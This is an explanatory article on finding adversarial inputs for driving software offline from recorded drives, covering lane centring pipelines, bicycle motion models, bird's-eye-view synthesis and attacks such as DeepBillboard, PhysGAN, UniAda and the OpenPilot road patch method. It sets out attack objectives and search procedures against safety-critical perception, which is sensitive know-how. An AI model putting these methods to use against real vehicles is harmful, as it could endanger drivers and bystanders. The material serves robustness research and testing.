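# Generating adversarial inputs for driving perception offline from recorded drives

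## Driving software, recorded drives and the feedback between them

Researchers generate adversarial inputs offline to find weaknesses in a car's camera software without driving the car. They start with a recording of an ordinary drive and alter part of the pictures, such as an area of the road surface. They then run the driving software on the altered pictures and calculate where the car would have gone. They adjust the alteration and repeat the process, often hundreds or thousands of times, to see whether any version makes the software steer wrongly.

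The calculation is difficult because driving is a feedback loop. If the software steers the car left, it changes what the camera records next, but a recording contains only what the camera recorded on the original drive. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook from Stanford courses, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that robots can work in unstructured surroundings because of this loop, in which a robot's actions affect its sensor data and the data affect its next actions. Offline testing methods differ mainly in how much of the loop they rebuild from the recording.

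### The lane centring pipeline

Automated lane centring is driver assistance that detects lane lines and steers to keep the car between them. It is Level 2 automation, so a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical system into lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. Its main example is OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a dashcam. One pass through the pipeline in version 0.7.0, from December 2019, runs as follows.

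1. The camera delivers 20 frames a second. The software crops each frame to the area that holds the road ahead and passes the lane detection network an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high.
2. The network outputs a left lane line, a right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each consists of 192 points, one for every metre ahead of the car, with an uncertainty score for each point and a confidence score for the whole line.
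3. The software fits a smooth curve (a third-degree polynomial) to each line. It then averages the predicted path with the centre line of the lane, giving more weight to whichever the network is more confident about. The result is the desired path.
4. A controller chooses the steering angle that best follows the desired path, given the car's speed and present steering angle.
5. The actuation stage turns the steering towards that angle. It sends 100 commands a second, five for each camera frame, and no command may change the angle by more than 0.25°.

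Several of these stages carry information over from one frame to the next. The network receives 512 numbers that one of its middle layers computed on the previous frame. The controller starts its search from its previous solution, and each steering command builds on the angle the last one reached. A false detection can therefore keep affecting the software's output for a while, independently of any change in what the camera records.

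Some developers train a single network to map images straight to a steering angle, with no lane lines or desired path in between. This end-to-end design makes weaknesses easier to look for in one respect, because the steering angle is the network's own output and a researcher can compute how it responds to a small change in every pixel. In a lane centring pipeline, the network outputs curves, and Sato and colleagues point out that much of the later processing, including the controller, is generally not differentiable with respect to the camera frame. The researcher then needs to optimise a differentiable substitute for the steering, called a surrogate objective.

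Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, called the modular pipeline the industry standard and gave accountability and safety as the reasons. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more recent move towards end-to-end systems, in which the boundaries between perception, planning and control blur or disappear. A weakness found in a lane centring pipeline may not exist in an end-to-end system, so researchers need to test for it separately.

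### Adversarial inputs and patches

An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. To find one, an optimiser adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error, within some limit on how far they may change, while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on fixed images. A patch is an altered area fixed to a surface in the scene. It is harder to design than a single altered image because the camera records it from a new distance and angle in every frame, and one pattern has to work in all of them.

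Attacks on image classifiers and object detectors have often handled changes in viewpoint with expectation over transformation (EoT), which optimises the input to work on average over randomly drawn viewpoints. EoT does not model how the car moves. This is a serious omission in lane centring, because the patch affects the steering, which determines the viewpoint from which the camera next records the patch.

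### Traces, open loop and closed loop

A trace is a recording of a drive, real or simulated, that contains the camera frames and the car's position, heading, speed and steering. The public dataset comma2k19, for example, holds more than 33 hours of traces that human drivers made between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 Toyota RAV4.

In an open-loop test, such as playing a trace to the software frame by frame, the inputs are fixed in advance, whatever the system outputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the car and so changes the system's next input.

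Suppose the driver in a trace kept to the centre of a straight lane. A researcher alters frame 1 so that the lane appears to bend right, and the software steers right. A real car would be pointing slightly to the right by frame 2, but the recorded frame 2 shows the lane lines as they appear from a centred car heading straight. Frame 2 is therefore the wrong input, and frame 3 is wrong by a larger margin.

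An open-loop test, which replays a recorded drive, can understate or overstate a danger, and replaying more frames does not show which. Every frame puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so a small, steady mistake looks harmless even though it would carry a real car over the line. The replay also leaves out the corrections a real car would make. If the car drifted right, its camera would show the left line farther away, and a working detector would steer it back.

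Closed-loop tests usually measure lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car and a reference path. Sato and colleagues measure it from the path the car takes without the attack, while Sato and Chen measure it from the lane centre. The two figures differ whenever the software does not keep the car in the lane centre on unaltered frames.

To reproduce the feedback between driving software and its camera input from a recorded drive, a researcher has to work out where the car would have been and what its camera would have recorded from there.

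### Where the car would have been

A motion model supplies the position. It is a set of equations that give the car's next position and heading from its current state, speed and steering. The usual choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and assumes that the tyres do not slip. Gammelli and colleagues write it for the midpoint of the rear axle. With their equations, and the simplest way of stepping them forward in time (the Euler method), the update is:

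x′ = x + v · cos θ · Δt

y′ = y + v · sin θ · Δt

θ′ = θ + (v / L) · tan φ · Δt

Here x and y are the position on the road, θ is the heading, v the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and Δt the length of the time step. The steering angle φ is the angle of the front wheels, which turn much less than the steering wheel. In the Nissan Leaf that Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) used for road measurements in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, the steering wheel angle is 17.3 times φ.

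Take a RAV4, whose wheelbase is 2.65 metres, travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) along the x axis with its front wheels turned 1° to the left. One camera frame lasts 0.05 seconds. In that time:

x′ = 0 + 20 · 1 · 0.05 = 1.00 m

y′ = 0 + 20 · 0 · 0.05 = 0 m

θ′ = 0 + (20 / 2.65) · 0.01746 · 0.05 = 0.0066 radians, or 0.38°

After one frame the car has turned a little but has not moved sideways. It starts moving sideways in the next frame, when the new heading enters the equation for y and produces a shift of 20 · sin(0.0066) · 0.05 metres, or 6.6 millimetres. If the wheels stay at 1°, each frame adds another 0.38° of heading, and the lateral deviation grows roughly with the square of the time. After 20 frames, or one second, the deviation is 1.25 metres, while the car in the recording is still in the middle of its lane.

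The Euler method holds the heading constant within each step, so it loses some accuracy. The exact arc for the same steering ends 1.32 metres to the side, while the Euler method with steps of 0.01 seconds gives 1.30 metres. Gammelli and colleagues describe more accurate methods, which need more calculation per step.

The equations also depend on the choice of reference point. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses a version of the model that follows a point halfway between the axles. That point does not travel exactly in the direction the car is facing, so the equations add an angle β = arctan(½ tan φ) to the heading in both position updates and multiply the turning rate by cos β. Engineers call β the slip angle, although the tyres in this model still do not slip. In the example above, the halfway point moves 8.7 millimetres sideways in the first frame, while the rear axle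 does not move sideways.

Real tyres do slip, and Aertssen and colleagues measured what it costs to ignore this. They drove the Leaf with a positioning unit accurate to about a centimetre, restarted the model from the measured state every tenth of a second, and let it predict the following five seconds from the steering that the driver actually applied. In steady cornering the size of the kinematic model's sideways error (root mean square) depended heavily on how hard the car was turning:

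| Lateral acceleration | Kinematic bicycle model | Model with simple tyre forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.06 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.21 m | 0.30 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.94 m | 0.46 m |

The RAV4 in the worked example turns at about 2.6 m/s², between the first two rows. In the two harder turns, the predicted circle was tighter than the real one because a slipping car runs wide. For a given steering angle, the kinematic model therefore tends to exaggerate how far a hard turn carries the car sideways. The error has much less time to build up in a one-second test than in a five-second prediction.

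Researchers accept the weaker model because it needs little information about the car. Sato and Chen needed only the wheelbase, whereas Aertssen and colleagues, who used the tyre model, had to weigh the car wheel by wheel, take its resistance to turning from an earlier study and fit the tyre stiffness to driving data.

### What the camera would have recorded

The pinhole camera is the standard model of how a scene becomes an image. It treats the lens as a single point through which every ray of light passes. A scene point that lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead lands in pixel column u and row w:

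u = α · X / Z + u₀

w = β · Y / Z + w₀

In these two equations, α and β are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths in pixels (this β is not the slip angle), and (u₀, w₀) is the centre of the image. Real lenses bend straight lines slightly, but software can correct this beforehand.

The division by Z makes a new viewpoint hard to draw. Suppose α is 900 pixels and the camera moves half a metre to the right. A point 10 metres ahead shifts 45 pixels to the left in the image, and a point 40 metres ahead shifts about 11. Each pixel of the recorded frame therefore has to move by an amount that depends on the distance to the point it shows, and a single frame does not contain those distances.

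A flat road supplies them. If every visible point lies on one known plane, then each pixel corresponds to exactly one place on that plane. In matrix form, a camera projects a point at road position (x, y) and height z by multiplying the vector (x, y, z, 1) by a matrix with three rows and four columns. That matrix has no inverse, which is another way of putting the missing distances. For a point on the road z is zero, so the column that multiplies z drops out and a 3×3 matrix H remains:

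λ · (u, w, 1)ᵀ = H · (x, y, 1)ᵀ

λ is a scale factor that one divides out at the end. H is a homography, a matrix that maps one view of a flat surface to another. H has an inverse unless the camera lies in the plane of the road, and the inverse maps each road pixel back to its position on the ground.

Applying the inverse homography to the whole frame produces a bird's-eye view, as if the camera had looked straight down. In this view, parallel lane lines appear parallel and every pixel represents the same distance on the road. A change in the car's position or heading therefore becomes a shift or rotation of the image, and a second homography turns the result back into a driver's view.

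The mapping is exact only for points on the road plane, because it extends each camera ray to the road even if the ray hits something else first. With a camera 1.2 metres above the ground, a point on another car's bumper, 0.6 metres high and 10 metres away, appears 20 metres away on the map. Rays to points at or above the camera's height never meet the road. *Developing a Purely Visual Based Obstacle Detection using Inverse Perspective Mapping* (2018) uses this distortion to detect obstacles by how badly the bird's-eye view stretches them, but the same distortion makes new frames less realistic. Lane detection is affected less than most tasks because lane lines are painted on the road and the crop removes much of the rest of the scene.

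*Enhancing Inverse Perspective Mapping for Automatic Vectorized Road Map Generation* (2026) notes that the road surface can differ from the flat plane used to calibrate the camera, and that the method cannot recover the height of a marking. In Sato and Chen's traces, the camera's position and the tilt of the ground varied, so they made a matrix by hand for each scene from lane markings and other road objects.

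Small calibration errors cause distance errors that grow with distance. Szulc and Iwanowski (2026) derive the rate of growth in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*. On a flat road, the distance D to a point in image row w is approximately K / (w − h), where h is the image row of the horizon and K is a constant of the camera. If the calibration misplaces the horizon by ε pixels, the error in distance is about (ε / K) · D². For a level camera with a focal length of 900 pixels, 1.2 metres above the road, K is 1,080, so one pixel of error shifts a point 10 metres away by 9 centimetres and a point 60 metres away by more than 3 metres. *Mobile Traffic Camera Calibration from Road Geometry for UAV-Based Traffic Surveillance* (2026) reports the same sensitivity for distant vehicles in drone footage.

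Szulc and Iwanowski studied fixed monitoring cameras in a simulated scene with perfectly flat ground. But a camera in a moving car pitches when the driver brakes, which moves the horizon in the image. Szulc and Iwanowski add that such errors mostly affect the distance ahead and have relatively little effect on sideways position. That helps lane centring, where sideways position matters most.

### The alternatives in order of cost

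Synthesising frames from a trace is one of several ways to find out how a car would respond to an altered scene. From the cheapest to the most expensive, they are:

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded frames | A trace | Every effect of the steering on later frames |
| Synthesising frames from a trace | A trace, a motion model and a calibrated view of the road | Tyre slip, the true shape of anything above the road, the reactions of other drivers |
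| Full simulator | A 3D model of the road, vehicle physics and a link to the driving software | Whatever the modelled scene and camera fail to reproduce |
| Test track | A car, a safety driver and a closed site | Ordinary traffic and the variety of real roads |
| Public road | A car, a safety driver and legal permission | Control over light, weather and traffic, and so exact repetition |

Replaying a recorded drive is enough to check something in a single frame, such as whether a detector finds the lane lines, but it doesn't directly show where the car would end up.

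The time and effort each run takes matter because an adversarial search needs many runs. Sato and Chen used 200 optimisation steps for each patch and generated patches for 100 road scenes and four lane detectors, which comes to 80,000 steps, each with its own sequence of frames. Nobody can drive a car down a road 80,000 times with a slightly different surface each time. A simulator could do it in principle, but Sato and colleagues argue against putting one inside the search because somebody would first have to build a detailed 3D scene of the particular road, and starting the simulator at every step would slow the search badly. More recent methods reduce the building work by reconstructing the street from the recording itself, for instance with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured 3D blobs.

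Simulators also have trouble reproducing a real car's timing. When Sato and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the LGSVL simulator, the simulator could not deliver frames fast enough for OpenPilot's control loop, which runs 100 times a second. They switched off OpenPilot's timer and ran exactly five control steps after each frame. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the parts of a real robot run in parallel at different rates, each using the latest data available, so frame-by-frame stepping leaves out delays that a real car has. Tests on synthesised frames leave out these delays too.

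A test track restores the real timing, tyres and camera, but it requires a car and a crew and allows only a few runs a day. A public road adds real traffic, but an experiment meant to make a car leave its lane can't be run there because it would endanger people who never agreed to take part.

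## Altering recorded video while the car's path stays fixed

The cheapest search for an adversarial input leaves every viewpoint in the recording as it is. The researcher alters some pixels in each frame, gives the altered frames to a steering network and compares its steering angles with those for the original frames. Write x₁ to x_N for the recorded frames, f for the network and Tᵢ for the operation that places an alteration τ in frame i. The search looks for the single τ that makes this sum as large as possible:

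Σᵢ | f(Tᵢ(xᵢ, τ)) − f(xᵢ) |

The sum does not include the car's motion, so the method needs no motion model or new views of the road. It needs only a recording and a network whose steering output is differentiable. All the attacks in this section use end-to-end networks, which meet that condition.

### Billboards and roadside signs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, looked for one billboard picture that would mislead a steering network in every frame as a car drove past. To locate the billboard in the footage, they marked its four corners with the motion tracker of a video editing program and corrected the positions by hand where necessary. Four pairs of matching points determine a homography, so the corners were enough to project a flat picture into each frame at the right size and slant. The viewpoints came from real footage, whereas EoT draws them at random.

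A pixel change that increases the error in one frame can reduce it in another. In each round, the search computed how the steering in each frame responded to the billboard's pixels and mapped those responses back onto the flat picture. It kept only the most influential pixels from each frame to limit conflicts between frames. It accepted a change if it raised the total steering error over all frames, and occasionally accepted one that lowered it to avoid getting stuck.

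Zhou and colleagues ran the search on seven short scenes from public driving datasets, each 20 to 80 frames long. The average steering error reached 41.93° in the worst case but varied widely between the four networks. For the most robust network, it ranged from 0.44° to 25.01°. The researchers attribute this robustness partly to the network's training images, which showed only the road surface, so a billboard beside the road influenced it less.

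The researchers also drove past a real billboard and then ran a network on the new footage. In six tests, the average error ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. This was a third to three quarters of what the search had predicted, even though the search used recordings of three slightly different routes. They had no self-driving car, so the network never controlled the steering.

Zhou and colleagues converted steering errors into distances by multiplying the car's speed by the elapsed time and the sine of the error. At 20 mph (8.9 metres a second), an error of 19.8° lasting a third of a second gives one metre, and 268 of 900 frames from the road tests exceeded that error. But the formula treats a steering error as an immediate change in the direction of travel, whereas in the kinematic bicycle model the car has to turn first. With the wheelbase of a RAV4, front wheels turned by 19.8° would move the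 car 0.58 metres sideways in a third of a second. If the 19.8° is instead the angle of the steering wheel, which one of the datasets records, the sideways shift is about 3 centimetres at the Nissan Leaf's steering ratio.

In *PhysGAN*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019) replaced the pixel-by-pixel search with a generator, a second network that learns to produce an altered roadside sign from 20 frames of video. They projected the sign into each frame using its four corners, as Zhou and colleagues had done. They trained the generator to change the predicted steering while keeping the sign close to the original picture. The largest steering error in any frame ranged from 10.4° to 21.85°, depending on the scene and the steering network.

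The paper's introduction describes the 21.85° figure as an average, but the results table lists it as the maximum over the frames of one scene. The maximum and the average were far apart in the road test. The largest error was 19.17°, in the last of 20 frames, when the sign was closest, while the mean size of the error over all 20 frames was 4.8°.

Kong and colleagues call these tests off-policy because the altered sign had no effect on where the car drove. As a rough closed-loop check, they had a person drive at 5 mph and turn the wheel once a second according to the calculated steering error. The car strayed up to 1.5 metres from its straight path with the altered sign, compared with 0.47 metres with the original. It travelled 2.2 metres between steering decisions, about five times as far as a car at 20 mph that makes 20 decisions a second. A single wrong output could therefore carry the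 car further than it would in normal driving.

### Steering and speed in UniAda

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these methods, also changes the network's speed control. It searches for a single pattern of small pixel changes and adds it to the whole image in every frame, so it doesn't need to track corners. Unlike a patch on a roadside object, which moves through the image as the car approaches, this pattern stays still and covers the sky as well. Only someone who could alter the camera's signal could apply it.

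The search tries to push each output of the network in a chosen direction, for example towards steering right and accelerating. For output i and frame x, the loss is:

Lᵢ = (1/s) · exp( −(dᵢ/s) · (mᵢ(x + τ) − mᵢ(x)) )

Here mᵢ is the network's output, dᵢ is +1 or −1 for the chosen direction, and s is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 2. The loss shrinks towards zero as the output moves in the chosen direction. Its gradient shrinks too, so frames where the pattern has pushed the output the wrong way influence the next step more than frames where it already pushes the output strongly the right way. The form of the loss comes from PhysGAN.

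The whole objective is a weighted sum of the steering loss and the acceleration loss, added up over all frames:

minimise over τ: Σₙ ( a_S · L_S(xₙ, τ) + a_A · L_A(xₙ, τ) )

No pixel value may change by more than 2 in simulated videos or 5 in real ones, on a scale from 0 to 255.

The weights a_S and a_A matter because one output may be much easier to shift than the other. With fixed equal weights, the search can spend most of its effort on the easy one. UniAda starts with both weights at one half and adjusts them after every small batch of frames:

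1. It measures the current pull of each goal on the pattern. This is Gᵢ, the average length of the gradient of Lᵢ with respect to the image, multiplied by aᵢ.
2. It divides each goal's current loss by its initial loss. Dividing that ratio by the average ratio of the two goals gives qᵢ, which is above 1 for the goal that lags behind.
3. It sets a target for each pull, equal to the average pull multiplied by qᵢ to the tenth power.
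4. It changes each weight slightly to bring Gᵢ closer to its target, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Raising q to the tenth power makes the correction very strong. Suppose the steering loss has fallen to 90% of its initial value and the acceleration loss to 60%. Then q is 1.2 for steering and 0.8 for acceleration, and the targets are 6.2 and 0.11 times the average pull. The weight on steering rises until the two goals progress at a similar rate.

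Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames each, seven from the CARLA driving simulator and seven from real drives. They attacked three networks: CILR and CILRS, which learned to copy expert driving in CARLA, and MotionTransformer, which learned from real footage and also receives optical flow, a map of how each part of the image is moving.

They compared UniAda with five alternatives, all free to alter the whole image within the same limit. DeepBillboard and DeepManeuver target steering only, and DeepManeuver's authors designed it for closed-loop tests in a simulator. Perturbation Attack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) compute a separate alteration for each frame. The last alternative is UniAda with equal weights. The table gives the mean change in the chosen direction, with steering in degrees and acceleration converted to km/h:

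| Method | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2° / 22.3 km/h | 25.6° / 19.6 km/h | 3.54° / 11.0 km/h |
| UniAda, equal weights | 22.2° / 21.9 km/h | 22.6° / 17.4 km/h | 3.08° / 1.13 km/h |
| DeepManeuver | 22.6° | 17.0° | 0.61° |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1° | 15.9° | 1.13° |
| Perturbation Attack | 16.6° / 18.9 km/h | 13.3° / 15.0 km/h | 2.69° / 1.53 km/h |
| FGSM | 1.00° / 10.8 km/h | 0.71° / 7.44 km/h | 1.10° / −0.41 km/h |

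The adaptive weights helped most where equal weights had made little progress on one goal. On MotionTransformer, they raised the speed change from about 1 to 11 km/h and hardly altered the steering. On CILRS, they added 7° of steering error, but the gain in speed was too small to distinguish from chance over five repetitions. Pursuing both goals together also worked better than pursuing either alone. On CILRS, searching only for steering errors reached 23.7°, compared with 29.2° for the joint search.

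The pattern shifted the steering by more than 3.5° in 96.3% of frames on CILRS and 33.5% on MotionTransformer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MotionTransformer was less affected because they left its optical flow input unaltered. They note that all their results on real videos depend on this one network, and that patterns made for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, although the two have nearly the same architecture.

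Two features of the evaluation make the large numbers hard to interpret as driving errors. First, the search computes a pattern for one video and the tests measure its effect on the same frames, so the results do not show what the pattern would do when seen from half a metre further left. Second, the changed outputs do not affect the recorded drive. In one simulated video of 18 frames, the car stops for a pedestrian. UniAda shifts CILRS's speed output by 22.9 km/h and its steering by 39.9° on average, but the car in the video still slows down and stops in its lane. The car's measured speed, which CILRS also receives as an input, keeps its recorded values too.

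### Comparing steering errors with where the car goes

All three methods assume that a larger steering error on recorded frames means greater danger on the road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested this assumption for unaltered scenes, using offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) tests.

The study used three networks from a public self-driving challenge, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which predict a steering angle from video. It described road scenes in the commercial simulator PreScan by 32 attributes, such as the weather and the shape of the road, and generated 90 scenarios that together contain every pair of attribute values.

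Each scenario served for two tests. In the offline test, the simulator drove the car along the road and recorded the frames with the correct steering angle for each. The measure was the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the network's angle θ̂ᵢ and the correct angle θᵢ:

MAE = (1/n) · Σᵢ | θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ |

In the online test, the network steered the simulated car, and the measure was the car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane during the drive. A network passed the offline test if its mean error was below 2.5° and the online test if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre.

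| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

Passing a scenario offline was weak evidence that a network would pass it online. Autumn failed online in 75% of the scenarios it had passed offline, not much below its failure rate of 84% over all scenarios. Offline failures were far more informative, since 74 of the 76 across the three networks were also failures online. In the two exceptions, the offline error was only just over the limit, and the road was so short that the drive ended before the car could drift a full metre.

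The percentages depend on where Ul Haq and colleagues set the limits. They chose 2.5° as the error that would move a car one metre sideways within 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which fits the simplified formula that Zhou and colleagues used (8.33 · 2.7 · sin 2.5° = 0.98 metres). In the bicycle model, a steady 2.5° error at the front wheels would move a RAV4 about 4.1 metres sideways in that time, so the offline test may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but that offline testing is still the more optimistic of the two. The rank correlation between the two measures, which does not depend on the limits, was below 0.5 for every network.

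The networks also drove badly. Each failed at least 72 of the 90 scenarios online, so there were many scenarios that could pass only offline. All three were trained on real footage and may have been less accurate on simulated images. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences with similar real ones, the average prediction errors differed by about 2° for Chauffeur and by less than 1° for the other two.

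They then looked for conditions, such as a certain type of road or weather, under which the offline test would be enough. The best rule they found was right only 71% of the time about whether the two tests would agree. The whole study covered more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

### How small errors accumulate

In one of the scenarios, the network's error was below 1° in every frame of the offline test, but online the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The bicycle model shows how this can happen. If the front wheels are off by a small constant angle δ (in radians), the lateral deviation y after t seconds is approximately:

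y ≈ δ · (v · t)² / (2L)

At 30 km/h, with a wheelbase of 2.65 metres, a steady steering error of 1° moves the car 1.5 metres sideways in about 2.6 seconds. If the error instead alternates between 1° left and 1° right with each frame, at 20 frames a second, the car moves only about 3 centimetres sideways in that time, because each turn cancels the last. The mean absolute error is 1° in both cases, since it leaves out the direction and order of the errors, which both affect the car's path.

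UniAda's measure keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. It therefore indicates the car's path better than the mean absolute error does, but it still measures the network's output at places the car would already have left.

Errors also grow because the car reaches positions that are rare in the network's training data. A network trained on good drivers has few examples of a car pointing at the kerb, so it may steer worse when that happens. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running garage, an end-to-end driving model, in a photorealistic simulator built from recorded drives. The model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when they placed the car at positions a human driver had reached inside junctions, and in 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

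### Newer networks and newer scores

The networks in the offline and online comparison date from 2016. Driving models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the two kinds of test remains. Gao and colleagues tested six recent models on turns. Four of them had scores on the second version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame, and these four planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. In closed loop, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the simulator, even though the criteria for passing were looser.

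How well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving depends on the score. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested both ways. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the closed-loop driving score and the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. However, the seven pairs of values in their table give −0.14. NAVSIM's combined score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight models.

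Eight models are a small sample, and the ranking still had errors. SafeDrive, a cautious model, came third in the open-loop score and fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations grow over a long route, for example when a slightly slow car misses a green light, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

*DriveE2E* (2025) contains some evidence in favour of open-loop tests. Among five models, the one with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop, but the best model differed between the two tests.

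The steering errors in DeepBillboard, PhysGAN and UniAda resemble the distance measure that predicted little, since they also measure how far an output moved from a reference, not what would happen next. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of training methods, open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, recommends treating even the better open-loop scores as proxy evidence and combining them with a closed-loop test.

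### Why a fixed path can also exaggerate an attack

None of these comparisons involved an adversarial input, so they don't show that UniAda's error of 29° would put a car off the road. Ul Haq and colleagues found that a large offline error almost always went with a failure online, but their large errors came from features of the scene that the network handled badly, such as a curved road in Chauffeur's case. A curve is still there when the car has moved half a metre. An optimiser fits an adversarial input to particular frames, so the input's effect may weaken or disappear if the car moves.

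A car that corrects itself can also limit the damage even if the input keeps its full effect. Take a simple controller that steers back towards the lane centre, and suppose that an attack adds a constant error b to its steering angle:

φ = b − k · y − c · θ

Here y is the lateral deviation, θ is the heading relative to the lane, and the positive constants k and c set how strongly the controller corrects y and θ respectively. In a recording of a car that stays centred, y and θ are zero in every frame, so an open-loop test measures an error of b whatever the values of k and c. On the road, the car drifts until the correction balances the attack, at y = b/k. If b is 1° and the controller corrects by 2° for every metre of deviation, the car settles half a metre from the centre and stays in its lane. If k and c are both close to zero, the same attack moves the car 1.5 metres to the side in less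 than three seconds at 30 km/h.

Zhou and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They warned that the network may correct a steering error in the next frame, so they designed their search to mislead it in every frame. But the frames in their search come from drives that the network did not steer. Suppose that in a recorded frame a sign stands 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, 16.7° from the centre of the camera's view. If the altered sign has already turned the car 10° to the left, the sign is 26.7° from the centre, outside the view of a camera that covers 25° on each side. The attack then ends before the last few frames, where Kong and colleagues measured their largest errors. If the car turns right instead, the sign moves towards the middle of the image and grows, and the recorded frames may understate its effect.

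Recent driving models correct themselves on straight road. Gao and colleagues started cars 25 metres before a junction with a heading error of 3°, and the error was gone by 10 metres before the junction. When they started cars half a metre to one side, between a fifth and a half of the offset remained at the junction entry. In one simulator, four of the models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but 33–56% of turns.

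The car had much less room for error inside a junction. Rotating it by 4° at the entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when it was rotated towards one side, which differed between models. Gao and colleagues also gave the car a wrong plan for half a second inside the junction, much as a brief adversarial input would. This turned the car by 3–6°, displaced it by no more than 10 centimetres, and also caused failures mostly on one side. An open-loop test would measure the same steering error for such a disturbance on a straight road, where the car would probably recover, as in a junction, where it might not.

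## The road patch method for synthesising the frames an attacked car would see

The searches in the previous section keep the camera on its recorded path, even when they strongly disturb the steering. The road patch method, which Sato and colleagues developed for OpenPilot, calculates where the attacked car would be after each frame and redraws the next recorded frame from that position. The idea comes from Google Street View, which synthesises views in every direction from a limited number of photographs. The method needs one trace of an ordinary drive, a copy of the lane centring software and a few of the car's parameters, such as its wheelbase.

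### Redrawing the recorded frames

For each frame, the program goes through the same cycle:

1. It maps the recorded frame to a bird's-eye view.
2. It draws the current version of the patch on the road in that view.
3. It takes the state of the car (position, heading and speed) that the motion model has calculated and subtracts the recorded state.
4. It shifts and rotates the bird's-eye view by the difference.
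5. It maps the result back to the driver's view.
6. It crops the frame to the area that the lane detection network receives.
7. It runs the lane centring software on the cropped frame and feeds the resulting steering angle to the kinematic bicycle model, which gives the car's state for the next frame.

In symbols, Iₜ is recorded frame t, P the patch, Rₜ the recorded state and Sₜ the calculated one. B is the mapping to the bird's-eye view and T the shift and rotation. Three equations then describe the whole cycle:

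Xₜ = crop( B⁻¹( T( place(B(Iₜ), P), Sₜ − Rₜ ) ) )

φₜ = ALC(Xₜ, Sₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, φₜ) + εₜ

Here Xₜ is the picture the network receives, φₜ is the steering angle, ALC is the lane centring software and M is the motion model. εₜ is a small random error that the researchers deliberately add during the search. The calculated drive starts from the recorded state (S₁ = R₁), so the patch is the only change to the first frame.

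The patch has to stay at one spot on the road while the car approaches. Sato and colleagues calculate how many pixels in the bird's-eye view equal a metre, and in each frame they move the patch towards the car by the distance the recorded car has covered since the previous frame. At 20 metres a second, a patch that starts 7 metres ahead is 6 metres ahead in the next frame. They mark the area for the patch by hand, following the width and shape of the lane.

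Suppose that after some frames the calculated car is half a metre to the left of the recorded one and points 2° further left. Its camera would record the road half a metre further to the right and rotated 2° clockwise, seen from above. A spot 20 metres straight ahead of the recorded car lies 1.2 metres to the right of the calculated car's line of travel, and one 60 metres ahead lies 2.6 metres to the right. Most of this offset comes from the heading, which contributes 0.7 metres at the nearer spot and 2.1 metres at the farther one. A small turn therefore changes the distant part of the picture long before the car has moved noticeably sideways.

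The program also shifts the bird's-eye view along the road, because the motion model has the car driving at the speed limit and the recorded driver may not have done so. If the car's calculated position is 2 metres ahead of its recorded one, the program moves the view 2 metres closer.

The method makes each synthesised frame from a new recorded frame rather than from the previous synthesised one, so errors in redrawing the picture depend only on how far apart the two cars are at that moment. Errors in the car's state do carry over, because each state is calculated from the one before.

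### Why one misread frame does almost nothing

If the network misreads a single frame, the controller may output a large steering angle, such as 90°. But the steering can turn by only 0.25° per 10-millisecond step, and the next frame arrives five steps later, so it turns by at most 1.25° before then. Sato and colleagues calculate that this moves a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres a second) sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

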